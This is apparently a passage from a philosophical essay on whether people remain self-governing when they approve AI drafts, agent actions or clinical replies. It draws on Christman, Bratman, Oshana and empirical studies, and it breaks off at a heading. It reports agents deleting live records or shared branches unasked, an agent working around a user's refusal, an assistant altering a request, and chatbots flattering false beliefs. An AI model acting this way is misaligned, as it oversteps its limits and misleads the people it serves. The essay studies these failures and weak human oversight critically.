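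### Messages that people disowned

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team had language models screen, rate and summarise the conversations so that no researcher had to read users' private messages. The models looked for three risks: that a conversation would lead the user to form false beliefs, to hand moral judgments over to Claude, or to hand over actions that ought to express the user's own values.

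To explain the last of these, Sharma and colleagues imagine someone who cares about a forest that developers want to clear. She has little time, so she asks an AI system to draft her comment to the planning authority. She understands the facts and knows what she values. But if the comment fails to express her position and she submits it anyway, her action does not match her values.

The models rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Severe forms of the other two risks were rarer, but each appeared in more than 0.01 per cent. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development. In one recurring pattern, users asked what to say to a romantic interest and received a finished text, with emojis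 and advice on how many hours to wait before sending it. They sent it with few or no changes and came back for the next one.

Sharma and colleagues stress that a risk is not yet a harm. A doctor also has great power over what a patient believes and does, and most patients are better off for it. The researchers therefore looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret. They found that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. One group of about fifty had sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that the chatbot had drafted or coached, and many regretted it straight away. The summary of these cases includes the phrases "It wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

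A language model wrote that summary, and its phrases illustrate what users said without quoting them, so the exact wording is weak evidence. The rates are also rough. The model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. On the other hand, the researchers could count regret only if the user returned to the same conversation to express it, so the figures leave out people who complained to a friend instead or never realised that anything was wrong.

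Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users approved of conversations with a moderate or severe risk more often than of conversations in general. They also gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Ratings were much lower where users had acted against their values, partly because the researchers used regret as one of the signs of such cases. A thumbs-up, which some developers use as training data, may therefore come from someone who does not yet know what the advice led to.

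People can also send a message that isn't theirs through inattention. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) tested an assistant that relied on its past dealings with a user to change what the user had asked for. In one version, the assistant drafted a suspension letter instead of a cancellation letter. Three quarters of the participants who received this letter sent it, including eleven who said at the end that they still intended to cancel. The error is obvious in those eleven cases. It is harder to judge the people who sent the letter because they had come to prefer suspension, since it is unclear whether that change of mind was really theirs.

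### Christman's conditions

Christman set out his fullest account of autonomy in *The Politics of Persons* (2009). Quante quotes its five conditions in *Autonomous by default* (2012). They apply to a person's basic values and commitments.

The first two cover competence, meaning the ability to form effective intentions and to reflect critically. Christman holds that forming such intentions takes social, bodily and emotional abilities as well as intellectual ones. A man who values honesty with his family but cannot tell them anything difficult without a script lacks some of this competence.

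Christman explains in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that the capacity to reflect is not enough for autonomy. Someone might be able to examine her motives but never do it, and act every day on motives she would reject if she did.

For that reason, Christman's third condition concerns how the person would react if she reflected on how she came to have the value. His example is a revolutionary who remains devoted to the cause only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, though she has forgotten it. If she would disown her devotion on learning this, her autonomy is in doubt even though she has no complaint now.

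The fourth condition is that this reflection would not leave her alienated from the value. For Christman, an alienated person feels that the trait constrains her like an outside force and wants to be rid of it, which is stronger than mild regret. In the 2009 version, she also judges that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life. A nurse who has grown blunter over twenty years of night shifts may dislike the change and still recognise it as part of who she has become. Christman deliberately requires less than wholehearted approval, because most people put up with parts of themselves that they don't admire.

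Finally, the person's reflection must be free of distortion. Christman's examples include drugs, intimidation, and an education that left a person few chances to raise questions. Without this condition, someone who controlled both a person's values and her thoughts about them could make her count as autonomous.

Alfred Mele's cases of implanted values show why the last condition matters. The mildest involves Beth, the professor whose dean had her brainwashed into working as hard as Ann. In a later case, manipulators take Sally, one of the gentlest people alive, and overnight give her the values of Chuck, a killer who spent years making himself callous. Sally wakes up wholeheartedly wanting to kill. In Mele's account, the manipulators bypassed her capacity to control her own mental life and left her with values she cannot shed. He makes an exception for people who arrange such a change for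 themselves, such as a smoker who hires a hypnotist.

Mele and Christman can disagree about a grateful victim. Beth's new values might lead her to welcome the brainwashing because it made her so productive, and she would then feel no alienation on learning her history. Christman can deny her autonomy only by showing that the brainwashing also distorted her reflection, whereas Mele doesn't need to ask what she would think of it. Both would probably treat the co-writing experiments as much milder. The assistants did seem to influence people partly without their noticing, but a half-point shift in opinion on standardised testing is not an entrenched value, and the writers could change their minds again after reading something else.

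### A test for the approver

Christman's account suggests that anyone who approves a draft could ask whether they would disown the result if they saw how the draft came to persuade them. This stretches his account somewhat, because he was concerned with basic commitments, and an opinion about fracking is rarely one. But people usually hold such opinions because of something more basic, such as how much they care about cheap energy or clean water, so the question is still reasonable.

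Suppose a woman in Williams-Ceci's second experiment was mildly against fracking and became undecided after writing with the assistant. She then learns about the hidden instruction and sees both her answers. If she says that the assistant raised a point about energy prices that she had never considered and is glad to know, she passes. She might instead say that she wrote those sentences only because they were on the screen, and ask to have her old answer back. An observer who knew only that her opinion had changed could not tell which she would say.

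The researchers told some participants about the bias after the task, and those participants did not move back. This falls short of this test because they heard that the assistant was biased, not that it had changed their minds, and most did not believe that it had. A writer who thinks "it was biased, but I ignored it" has not considered how her own opinion arose. The researchers could have come closer by showing people the answers they gave weeks earlier and asking whether they now stood by those or their later ones. If most chose the later answers after seeing the evidence, that would count in favour of the assistant's influence.

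Suppose one of the fifty message senders has quarrelled with his sister. The chatbot drafts a cold, well-organised letter listing her faults. He sends it, rereads it an hour later and feels sick. He already knows how the letter came about, because he watched it appear on his screen, and he disowns it, so he seems to fail the test.

But he disowns an action, because it conflicts with his concern for his sister, which he had before he opened the chatbot and still has. On Christman's account, his values are authentic but he fell short in competence, because he failed to form an intention that expressed them. In one respect he is better placed than the woman who wrote about fracking, because if the assistant changed what she cares about as well as her conclusion, she may no longer hold the values that would have led her to object.

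### Problems with the test

The same chatbot might also shape the reflection. A user who wonders whether she relies on it too much may well ask it. Sharma and colleagues found that in many conversations carrying a risk of false belief, users repeatedly sought confirmation, received it and built on it. Most of the users who had acted on false beliefs continued to hold them. Christman answers that distorted reflection doesn't count. However, his earlier chapter describes distorting factors as ones that guarantee a particular result, whereas a flattering chatbot only makes one answer more likely. Christman acknowledges that the condition needs refining, because everyone's reflection is distorted to some degree.

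Quante argues further that if the person's present outlook sets the standard for the imagined reflection, she may feel no alienation even though she should. If an observer sets it using general assumptions about what people want, the test is no longer about her. The difficulty is partly practical for an approver, who can reduce it by reflecting away from the chatbot, ideally with someone who disagrees with her. This makes it harder for one source to supply both the opinion and the reasons for keeping it, though it does not restore her earlier outlook.

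Psychologists have found that people often misidentify the causes of their own behaviour, as the writers seem to have done, so it might seem unreasonable to make autonomy depend on reflection. Christman replies that his test does not require a person to know herself accurately. She speaks for her values because it is for her to decide which ones to adopt, even if others understand her psychology better. But she still needs an accurate account of where an opinion came from before she can respond to it, and when she has used a writing assistant, she will probably have to get that account from someone else.

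A different objection is that nobody chooses the parents, schools and neighbours who give them their first opinions, so if unchosen influences took away people's autonomy, nobody would be autonomous. Christman answers that autonomy depends on a person's attitude to a value given its history, not on her attitude to the history alone. Someone might think their parents were too strict and still accept the person they became. By the same reasoning, the woman who wrote about fracking could still pass the test if she resents the hidden instruction but keeps her new opinion because she finds it sound.

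Upbringing also differs from a writing assistant in ways that Christman's reply leaves out. Parents usually teach their children to question things, eventually including the parents themselves. Children also meet teachers, friends and rivals who pull them in other directions. A chatbot that millions of people use may pull them all in the same direction. That would matter a great deal for public opinion, but it is not clear that it would make any one user less autonomous.

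The regrets in Sharma's study may be poor evidence of lost autonomy. The man who wrote to his sister might say "it wasn't me" only because she stopped speaking to him. If she had apologised, he might have praised the chatbot and claimed the letter as his own. Christman himself cites evidence that people credit themselves with their successes and blame circumstances for their failures.

His conditions do allow a reply, because they require sustained reflection in a variety of circumstances, which one bad evening does not provide. The man would have to ask whether he would still disown the letter if it had worked. Someone who regrets a message before any answer arrives cannot be reacting to the answer. The summary of the fifty cases mentions instant regret, but it does not show how many people felt it before they had an answer. Likewise, some users who were pleased with the outcome might disown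 a successful message if they thought about how they came to send it, but the study has no way to identify them.

Quante thinks that disowning something can be a sign of autonomy, because the person is judging her own conduct and finding it wrong. The man's regret shows that his judgment is working again, even if it was not working when he pressed send. Quante would assume that adults govern themselves unless there are specific reasons to doubt it. This approach suits the approval of AI drafts because nobody could apply Christman's test to every email. But if a person has sent fifty scripted messages in a row to someone she loves, an observer has a specific reason to ask whether she is governing herself.

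### The person who gladly defers

Suppose a man asks a chatbot about everything. It tells him what to cook, which friends to see, how to answer his mother and how to vote. He used to agonise over these decisions, and now he is happy. He knows exactly how he came to live like this and has no wish to change.

Some users in the study by Sharma and colleagues came close to this, but few of them sound happy. One summary describes people who asked whether to shower or eat first and who became distressed at the thought of reaching their message limit. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as harmful in itself, since some adults willingly enter relationships in which another person has authority. They also point out that losing a skill need not disempower anyone. For example, people who use satellite navigation are not disempowered by losing the ability to steer by the stars.

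Christman has to count the contented man as autonomous if the man meets his conditions, and he can meet most of them. He accepts how his habit arose, and he can fit it into his life story as the time when he stopped worrying. His competence is less certain, because a man who has not answered his mother himself for three years may have lost the ability. It also matters whether he could reconsider the arrangement without consulting the chatbot. If he spent a month without it, reflected and then returned gladly, Christman would have no further objection.

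In *Personal Autonomy and Society* (1998) and later work, Marina Oshana argues that autonomy depends on a person's actual situation as well as their attitudes. In her view, autonomous people have a range of real options and can, without risking punishment, pursue goals that differ from those of whoever has authority over them. Her best-known example is a woman who gives up a career as a doctor to live under the Taliban. The woman embraces a life of obedience out of religious conviction and finds it fulfilling. Oshana argues that the woman is not autonomous, because other people now control her life and she could not regain control if she changed her mind.

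Christman objects that Oshana's account turns autonomy into a particular ideal of how to live. A nun or a soldier may have thought harder about obedience than most people think about independence, and a theory on which they don't govern themselves gives others an excuse to discount what they say. In Christman's political philosophy, a government is legitimate only if autonomous citizens can endorse it, so denying someone's autonomy threatens their standing as a citizen. Oshana can reply that people deserve a hearing whether or not they are autonomous, and that it doesn't help a woman to describe her as self-governing when others decide whether she may leave the house.

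The man with the chatbot falls somewhere between these cases. Nobody will punish him for ignoring its advice, and he can stop using it at any time, so he seems far more independent than the woman in Oshana's example. But the company that runs the chatbot can change it overnight. If a new version advised him to see less of his friends, his life would change direction without his having decided anything, and he might be just as content. On Oshana's account, this should worry him because it concerns who has power over his life. On Christman's account, it would be a problem only if he came to reject the change on reflection.

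Christman's question about influence is more useful than Oshana's when someone approves a single draft, since Oshana's conditions hardly vary from one letter to the next. Oshana's question becomes hard to avoid when someone approves drafts all day for years. It is also easier to check, because an observer could find out whether the man is able to write to his mother without help, but cannot see whether he would feel alienated after sustained reflection.

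### Assistants that ask questions

Telling the man to stop using the chatbot would also have a downside. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues that modern life presents people with more decisions than they can handle well, so those who refuse AI help may become ineffective, especially if they compete with people who accept it. Koralus calls this a loss of agency. People who accept the help risk what he calls a loss of autonomy, in which the AI sets their priorities in a kind of "autocomplete for life".

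Koralus rejects the popular solution of building assistants that gently steer people towards what is good for them. This resembles the nudge, a policy that changes what people tend to choose without removing any option, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan they are free to leave. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends nudges partly by arguing that every choice has to be presented in some way, so some steering is unavoidable. Koralus replies that many ways of presenting a choice lead to roughly the same results, and that researchers have to work hard to find ones that don't. Some of the effects they find also shrink as people gain experience. Designers who steer people therefore can't claim they had no alternative.

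Koralus's alternative is an assistant modelled on Socrates that would ask questions to help people examine a matter and reach their own view. It might have asked the man who had quarrelled with his sister what he wanted her to understand and how he hoped they would be getting on in a year. It would still have saved him some effort, for example by keeping track of what he had said, but he would have decided the purpose of the letter before any draft existed. The analysts' experiment gives one reason to be cautious about asking people first, because many participants dropped a stated view once the agent argued against it. Unlike that agent, Koralus's assistant would not argue for a side.

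Questions can also steer what a user writes. Asking "What has she done to hurt you?" would produce a different letter from asking "What do you miss about her?", and the man would probably feel that either letter was entirely his own. The co-writing experiments give reason to take this concern seriously, because participants' views moved towards suggestions they had not accepted. Koralus could answer that users can notice and challenge a leading question more easily than a half-finished sentence. That is plausible, but it needs to be tested with an experiment like Williams-Ceci's in which the assistant asks slanted questions instead of suggesting slanted words.

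The Socratic assistant also gives back some of the work that people wanted to avoid. Someone with forty messages to answer does not want to discuss each one, and for most of them a draft will do no harm. It would make more sense for the assistant to ask questions only about messages that express what someone values, such as a letter to an estranged sister. Even then, people may not welcome the questions. Users in Sharma's study gave better ratings than usual to conversations that risked taking decisions out of their hands, and someone who wants a finished letter can easily get one from another chatbot.

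## Permission requests from coding agents

Coding agents write software, run it and fix what fails. An agent that asks permission before each step can require dozens or hundreds of decisions from a developer in a day. She often can't leave requests until tomorrow, as she could with messages, because the agent waits until she answers. By evening she may not remember any of her decisions, so it makes little sense to apply Christman's test and ask whether she would disown each one after long reflection. It is more useful to ask how her approvals fit with one another and with what she set out to do. The philosopher Michael Bratman has built a theory of self-governance around that kind of fit.

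### What the agent asks for

Anthropic explains in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that when users approve actions by hand, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file. This was the general default until August 2026, and users can still choose it. A command is a line of text that makes the computer do something, such as list the contents of a folder or delete a database. Some commands leave no trace in the finished program, so a developer who checks every line of a web page will not see that an agent read a file of passwords while repairing the page.

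A developer can approve the agent's work in three ways. She can approve each action as it comes up, approve the agent's plan for the whole job before it starts, or give a standing permission, which approves a whole class of future actions in advance. Some standing permissions are narrow, such as one that lets the agent run a program that tidies the layout of code. Others are very broad. A developer who tells Claude Code to stop asking about Python commands has allowed it to run any Python program, which can do almost anything she can do on her computer.

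Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 research proposals with five commercial agents. They found that the commercial agents often make users choose between constant permission requests and automatic review by another AI system, over which users have little control.

### How often people refuse

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of requests for single actions but reject 39 per cent of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

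A high approval rate doesn't by itself show inattention, because most requests are harmless. Suppose a developer ought to refuse a share *p* of all requests. She catches a share *c* of these and also refuses a share *f* of the harmless ones. Her overall refusal rate is then

*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*

An attentive developer and an inattentive one can have the same approval rate. If 3 per cent of requests are bad and the attentive developer refuses only those, she refuses 3 per cent of all requests. If 10 per cent are bad and the inattentive developer refuses 13.6 per cent of those and 1.8 per cent of the rest, she also refuses about 3 per cent.

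To estimate *c*, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company for a coding study. In each session, the company replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more other requests.

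Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent is between different groups of people. Unless the timing of the command was randomised, the later group may have included more people who click quickly. The testers also worked in a study environment, where a mistake could not damage anything of theirs. They knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual, but they did not know that the study was about approvals. Developers protecting their own work might do much better, but the improvement would have to be large for their approval to be a reliable safeguard.

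Some evidence from real work shows that these failures are not confined to paid testers. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action, on the level of deleting records from a live database, that the user had not explicitly requested. Flagged sessions are unusual, so this figure does not measure how often such harm occurs in general.

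The difference between actions and plans is harder to interpret. Developers may read plans more carefully because a plan arrives once, in ordinary language, before any work is done. But they may also find more to change in a plan. A rejected plan usually comes back revised, so rejecting it can be an ordinary part of deciding what to do, whereas refusing a command is closer to stopping the agent.

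Many users avoid the requests. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. According to Anthropic, 5 per cent allow any command and another 43 per cent have rules with nearly the same effect. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule, so the proportion of active users who let the agent run almost any command without approval could be almost half or about a quarter. At some time, 62 per cent of users had switched the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

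### How developers say they decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half of the 107 said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests began to look alike. Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

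The developers described more than approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with answering too many requests. About three quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or obtain extra privileges. More than four fifths said they were more willing to approve actions in an isolated environment, where little can go wrong, and 56 per cent said they would never give an agent full administrative control of their machine. These answers suggest that many developers give more attention to requests with higher stakes. But these habits are self-reported, and the testers' results give reason to doubt that brief, selective checks catch much.

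Developers who carefully review the code that agents write do not always review agents' actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not, even after the researchers allowed for how long and how often they had used agents.

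Wu and colleagues do not treat these approvals as mistakes, since a familiar command may need only a glance. They did not ask which actions the developers had approved in advance through settings. A developer who approves a request to run her tests with little review may have decided months ago that tests are safe. Whether she is governing herself depends on that earlier decision, which researchers cannot learn about by counting clicks.

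### Bratman on plans and policies

Bratman set out his theory in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He started from the fact that people settle some questions in advance, because they have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others and with their later selves. A woman may want both to visit Boston on Thursday and to stay at home. If she intends to go, she has settled the matter, so she turns down an invitation for Thursday and starts to think about flights. She does not need to choose a flight yet, because plans are usually partial and people fill them in as the time approaches.

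Intentions come with rational requirements that desires lack. A person's plans must be consistent with one another and with her beliefs. If she intends an end, she must also intend the means she thinks necessary, in time to use them. She should not reopen a settled question without a reason. In Stanford News' *Humans make plans to gain autonomy over their lives, Stanford scholar says*, Bratman describes fitting plans together in this way as part of unified thinking about what one is doing.

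A policy is an intention about recurring situations, such as the intention to wear a seat belt whenever one drives. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), Bratman discussed policies about what to count as a reason. A quick-tempered man might adopt a policy of giving no weight to revenge when he decides what to do. He will still want revenge at times, but he won't treat that desire as a reason to act. Bratman thinks that policies like this represent where a person stands, because they organise thought and action over years. They offer an answer to the regress in Frankfurt's theory. A second-order desire may be just another passing state, but the man's policy connects what he decided last winter with how he treats his brother today.

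In *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* (2018), Bratman asks what it takes for someone to govern herself over time. He argues that she must govern herself at each point, which requires coherent plans and policies that guide her actions. Her attitudes at different times must also connect, with earlier intentions shaping later ones and later thinking referring back to earlier plans. Bratman compares this to people acting together, though here the partners are one person at different times. He discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's young man, who must choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, when neither choice is clearly better. If he decides to stay, leaves the next morning and turns back at noon, without learning anything new, he might be able to defend each decision separately, but he has not followed any course through the day.

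Critics have questioned the second half of this account. *On self-governance over time (2021)* accepts that self-governance can explain why a person's plans should cohere at one time, but expresses doubt that it can explain why she should keep to them later. Hinchman (2017) argues that intentions can be stable without the resulting conduct being the person's own. His example is an addict who does not want his addiction but plans around it, perhaps saving money and arranging his week so that he never runs out of the drug. His plans fit together well, but they serve an addiction he would rather be rid of. Stability is therefore not enough to make conduct a person's own, and a developer's rules would also need some connection with what she cares about.

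### A developer's Monday

Suppose a developer at a company that sells ferry tickets has one day to move the website to a new payment provider. Her policy is that saving time never counts as a reason to put customers' data somewhere less secure.

If she approves each action, she may answer a hundred requests. In the forty-first, the agent asks to copy some customer records into a temporary folder for testing, and she approves it because the folder is on her own machine. In the eighty-seventh, it asks to send that folder to an outside test server. The request shows the folder's name but not its contents, and she approves that too. She has now broken her policy without deciding to. Neither approval was plainly wrong when she gave it, and nothing on the screen connected the two requests.

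Designers could show reviewers how an agent's steps add up. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow (2026)*, 80 volunteers reviewed an agent's proposed actions on one of four displays. Two displays contained the same facts, but one listed the history chronologically while the other organised it around the accumulating consequences. Comparing such displays can separate the effect of knowing more from the effect of seeing how the steps add up.

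Now suppose the agent asks her to approve a plan. At half past nine it proposes to build new payment pages, test them with copied customer records, switch the site over and delete the old pages. She sends the plan back, asking the agent to test with invented customers instead and to keep the old pages for a month because refunds still go through them. Her concern for customers' data shapes every later step of the revised plan, including steps she will never see.

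The plan still leaves out details, which the agent will fill in. In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work in a software project. The agent began deleting branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Similarly, the developer could accept a step called "remove unused files" without agreeing with the agent about which files are unused.

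If she uses standing permissions, she may have made most of her decisions weeks earlier. Her rules let the agent edit files in the project folder and run tests, but forbid it to open the customer database. On Monday she receives a handful of requests and spends the day deciding how refunds should work. Whether she has governed the agent's hundred actions depends on whether the rules reflect her own policy and how well they fit this job.

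### Delegation as self-governance

A developer who sets good rules seems to govern her work better than one who approves a hundred requests individually. Her rules reflect what she cares about and apply equally throughout the day. They are more than a convenience because, on Bratman's theory, people with limited attention govern themselves largely by settling things in advance. If they reconsidered every matter whenever it came up, they would have no attention left for the decisions that need it.

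Handing over a decision can itself be an autonomous act if the person has the right to hand it over, which company law, for example, does not always allow. Christman held that this can be true of nuns and soldiers. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy*, Gerald Dworkin cites Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him. Ulysses limited his own freedom so that his considered judgment would prevail over the Sirens' song.

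In *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy, and the Division of Deliberative Labor* (2010), Luca Ferrero compares deciding in advance to dividing work between people. Someone who thinks a matter through on Sunday can act on Monday without deliberating again, and she can normally trust her decision because she was better placed to deliberate on Sunday. On this view, a developer who lets her agent run tests without asking is relying on her own earlier thinking, even though the software runs the tests.

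Some evidence suggests that experienced developers delegate deliberately. According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, an earlier study by Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically about 20 per cent of the time, compared with over 40 per cent among people with 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People who had stopped caring would be unlikely to interrupt more, so experienced users seem to have moved their attention from the requests to the work.

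In Wu's survey, differences between developers explained about 28 per cent of the variation in how much independence they gave agents, and differences between kinds of work explained about 2 per cent. Most of the variation was explained by neither. These results are roughly what one would expect if each developer had her own policy, but also if each acted out of habit and paid little attention to the stakes. Wu and colleagues' interpretation is closer to the second.

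### Rules that nobody quite decided on

A developer may also grant a standing permission because she has given up on reviewing requests. Bratman describes a pianist who plays every evening and knows that a second glass of wine at dinner spoils his performance, but each night, when it is in front of him, he wants it anyway. A policy of stopping at one glass protects his playing from a preference that will pass by morning. A tired developer who clicks "don't ask again" at four o'clock, after eighty requests, does the opposite by turning a passing wish to be left alone into a rule that will still apply when she is rested. In Ferrero's terms, she has given the work of deliberating to her tired self, who is least fit to do it.

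Anthropic believes that many users set up their broadest rules for convenience. Convenience can be a good reason. Someone writing a game for her nephew on a spare laptop may decide that speed matters more than the small risk of losing the game, and a rule that allows everything would then match her priorities. The share of users with broad rules is therefore not a measure of how many have stopped governing their agents. Salerno and colleagues similarly think designers should not treat repeated clicks as evidence of a stable preference.

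Breadth is a problem even for a rule that someone adopts when fresh. Nobody can foresee every case an ordinary policy will cover, but the person who has the policy is usually there to make exceptions. A driver with a policy of wearing a seat belt will take it off if the car catches fire, without abandoning the policy. A standing permission applies even when the developer who granted it is away, and software that merely matches commands against a rule will not detect an exception. The developer therefore needs to anticipate more exceptions than she would for a policy she carried out herself.

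People may respond to this difficulty by writing rules that leave most decisions to be made case by case. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a lounge pass at the airport. One group approved or refused each action. Another first set rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing things, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules.

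The group that wrote rules let through about 60 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 40 per cent in the group without rules. Most of these actions went ahead because people approved them when the assistant asked. Seventeen of the 35 rule-writers approved at least one action they had said beforehand the assistant should never take. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already been careful, but Yan cannot tell, because the groups differed in several ways and people who see the details of a case sometimes have good reason to change their minds. Participants felt highly in control whichever method they used.

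On Bratman's theory, "ask" is a policy only about procedure, committing the developer to think about each case when it arrives. That is sensible for a purchase or a deletion, and it takes her little effort if such cases are rare. But if she then approves the requests without thinking, she has not made the decision either in advance or at the time.

One of Wu's respondents complained that agents added more work than they saved, but that developers were under great pressure to use them. Suppose a developer under such pressure from her employer writes careful, consistent rules that let her agent do far more than she thinks wise, because she could not otherwise meet her deadlines. Like Hinchman's addict, she plans skilfully for something she does not accept. She might still endorse keeping her job, and if so, the rules express a compromise of her own. But an observer who saw only her orderly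 rules would not know that she objected to them.

### Telling a policy from a surrender

A standing permission is more likely to be the developer's own policy if she knows what it covers. She should be able to describe the worst that the rule allows and explain why she accepts it, even if she can't predict every command. A developer who has allowed all Python commands but thinks she has only allowed the agent to run her tests couldn't do this. Yan suggests that software show people examples of the actions a rule would cover before they choose it. The examples would help most if they included one that the developer would probably refuse, since routine examples alone would only reassure her.

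She also has to be able to revoke the rule. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents let users change their permissions over time, an option missing from most of the research proposals. The option is of little use to someone who has forgotten that the rule exists, and one developer in Salerno's interviews wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active. Revoking a rule also doesn't undo what an agent has already done, such as deleting a database. Wu and colleagues collected responses on what would justify giving agents more independence, and about a fifth were requests for ways to limit or undo the damage from mistakes.

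A refusal can also be narrow or broad. One of Salerno's interviewees turned down several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued another way. He could not tell whether the new approach fit what he had meant by refusing. A developer who refuses to let an agent open a file of passwords may want it to try something else, or to give up any approach that needs a password. Unless she can tell the agent which she means, refusing permission may not give her back control of the work.

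Finally, she must review the rule from time to time. She could set a date, or check her permissions whenever she starts a new project or the agent surprises her. To review a rule properly, she needs to know what the agent did under it, but only 20 per cent of the developers in Wu's survey kept or audited records of their agents' actions. Frequent reviews would bring back the fatigue that led people to write rules. A monthly review of the agent's twenty most consequential actions would probably do more for her self-governance than answering two thousand permission requests.

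A rule can meet these conditions even if it was made carelessly. The developer who was exhausted when she clicked "don't ask again" at four o'clock could read the rule the next morning, narrow it to the tests she had in mind and keep it. It would then connect her earlier and later decisions in the way Bratman describes. A carefully written rule can stop meeting the conditions if she moves to a project with real customers and never looks at it again.

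Developers sometimes use permission settings they never decided on. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans start with an automated check in place of most permission requests, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. Whether or not the check catches more than she would, a developer who reads the notice about this default and keeps it has made a decision, much as an employee does who considers a pension plan and stays in it. A developer who closes the notice unread has formed no intention about the setting, so she has no policy on it under Bratman's theory, which treats a policy as a kind of intention.

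## Clinicians who sign AI-drafted messages and advice

The competence condition requires that self-governing people have the abilities their decisions call for. A doctor who has lost the ability to recognise a bad draft may not notice, and regaining it is harder than rewriting an unsuitable permission rule, which a developer can do in a minute. In medicine, researchers can measure some of these abilities by checking whether doctors correct a wrong dose or find a growth in the bowel.

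### From the patient's question to the doctor's reply

Many patients now write to their doctors through a portal, a secure website or app connected to the medical record. Answering these messages adds to the desk work that already fills nearly half the working day of doctors who see outpatients, according to *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026). In hospitals that use drafting software, a language model reads the patient's message, often along with parts of the record, and writes an answer. The draft appears in the doctor's inbox with the patient's message, and she can send it unchanged, edit it, or ignore it and write her own.

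*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) covers 35 studies of AI-drafted messages. Most of the hospitals that tried the drafts with real patients used the record system made by the American software company Epic, often with GPT-4. Clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. These figures suggest that clinicians don't approve drafts automatically, but they don't show whether clinicians checked the medical advice, because an edit may only add the patient's first name.

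In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors check AI-drafted replies to patients. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages in a simulated inbox, each with a drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two thirds of these on average, and only one doctor corrected all four. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors missed the problem in each faulty draft.

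Doctors sent between 35 and 45 per cent of the faulty drafts without editing them. They edited roughly another quarter but left the error in. Nine in ten of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy, and three quarters called them safe to use.

The study was small, with twenty doctors and four errors, and the doctors had never met the patients. A family doctor might notice at once that a draft had overlooked her own patient's kidney disease. Every doctor worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many mistakes they would have made on their own. Fatigue probably explains little of the result, since 18 messages is a short session compared with a day of requests from a coding agent.

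Human review works much better on some other documents. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinics, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. A reviewer can compare a dictated note with what the doctor said, but a doctor has nothing to compare a drafted reply with unless she works out her own answer. *For the record* also warns that omissions are especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the page.

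### How drafts change what doctors write

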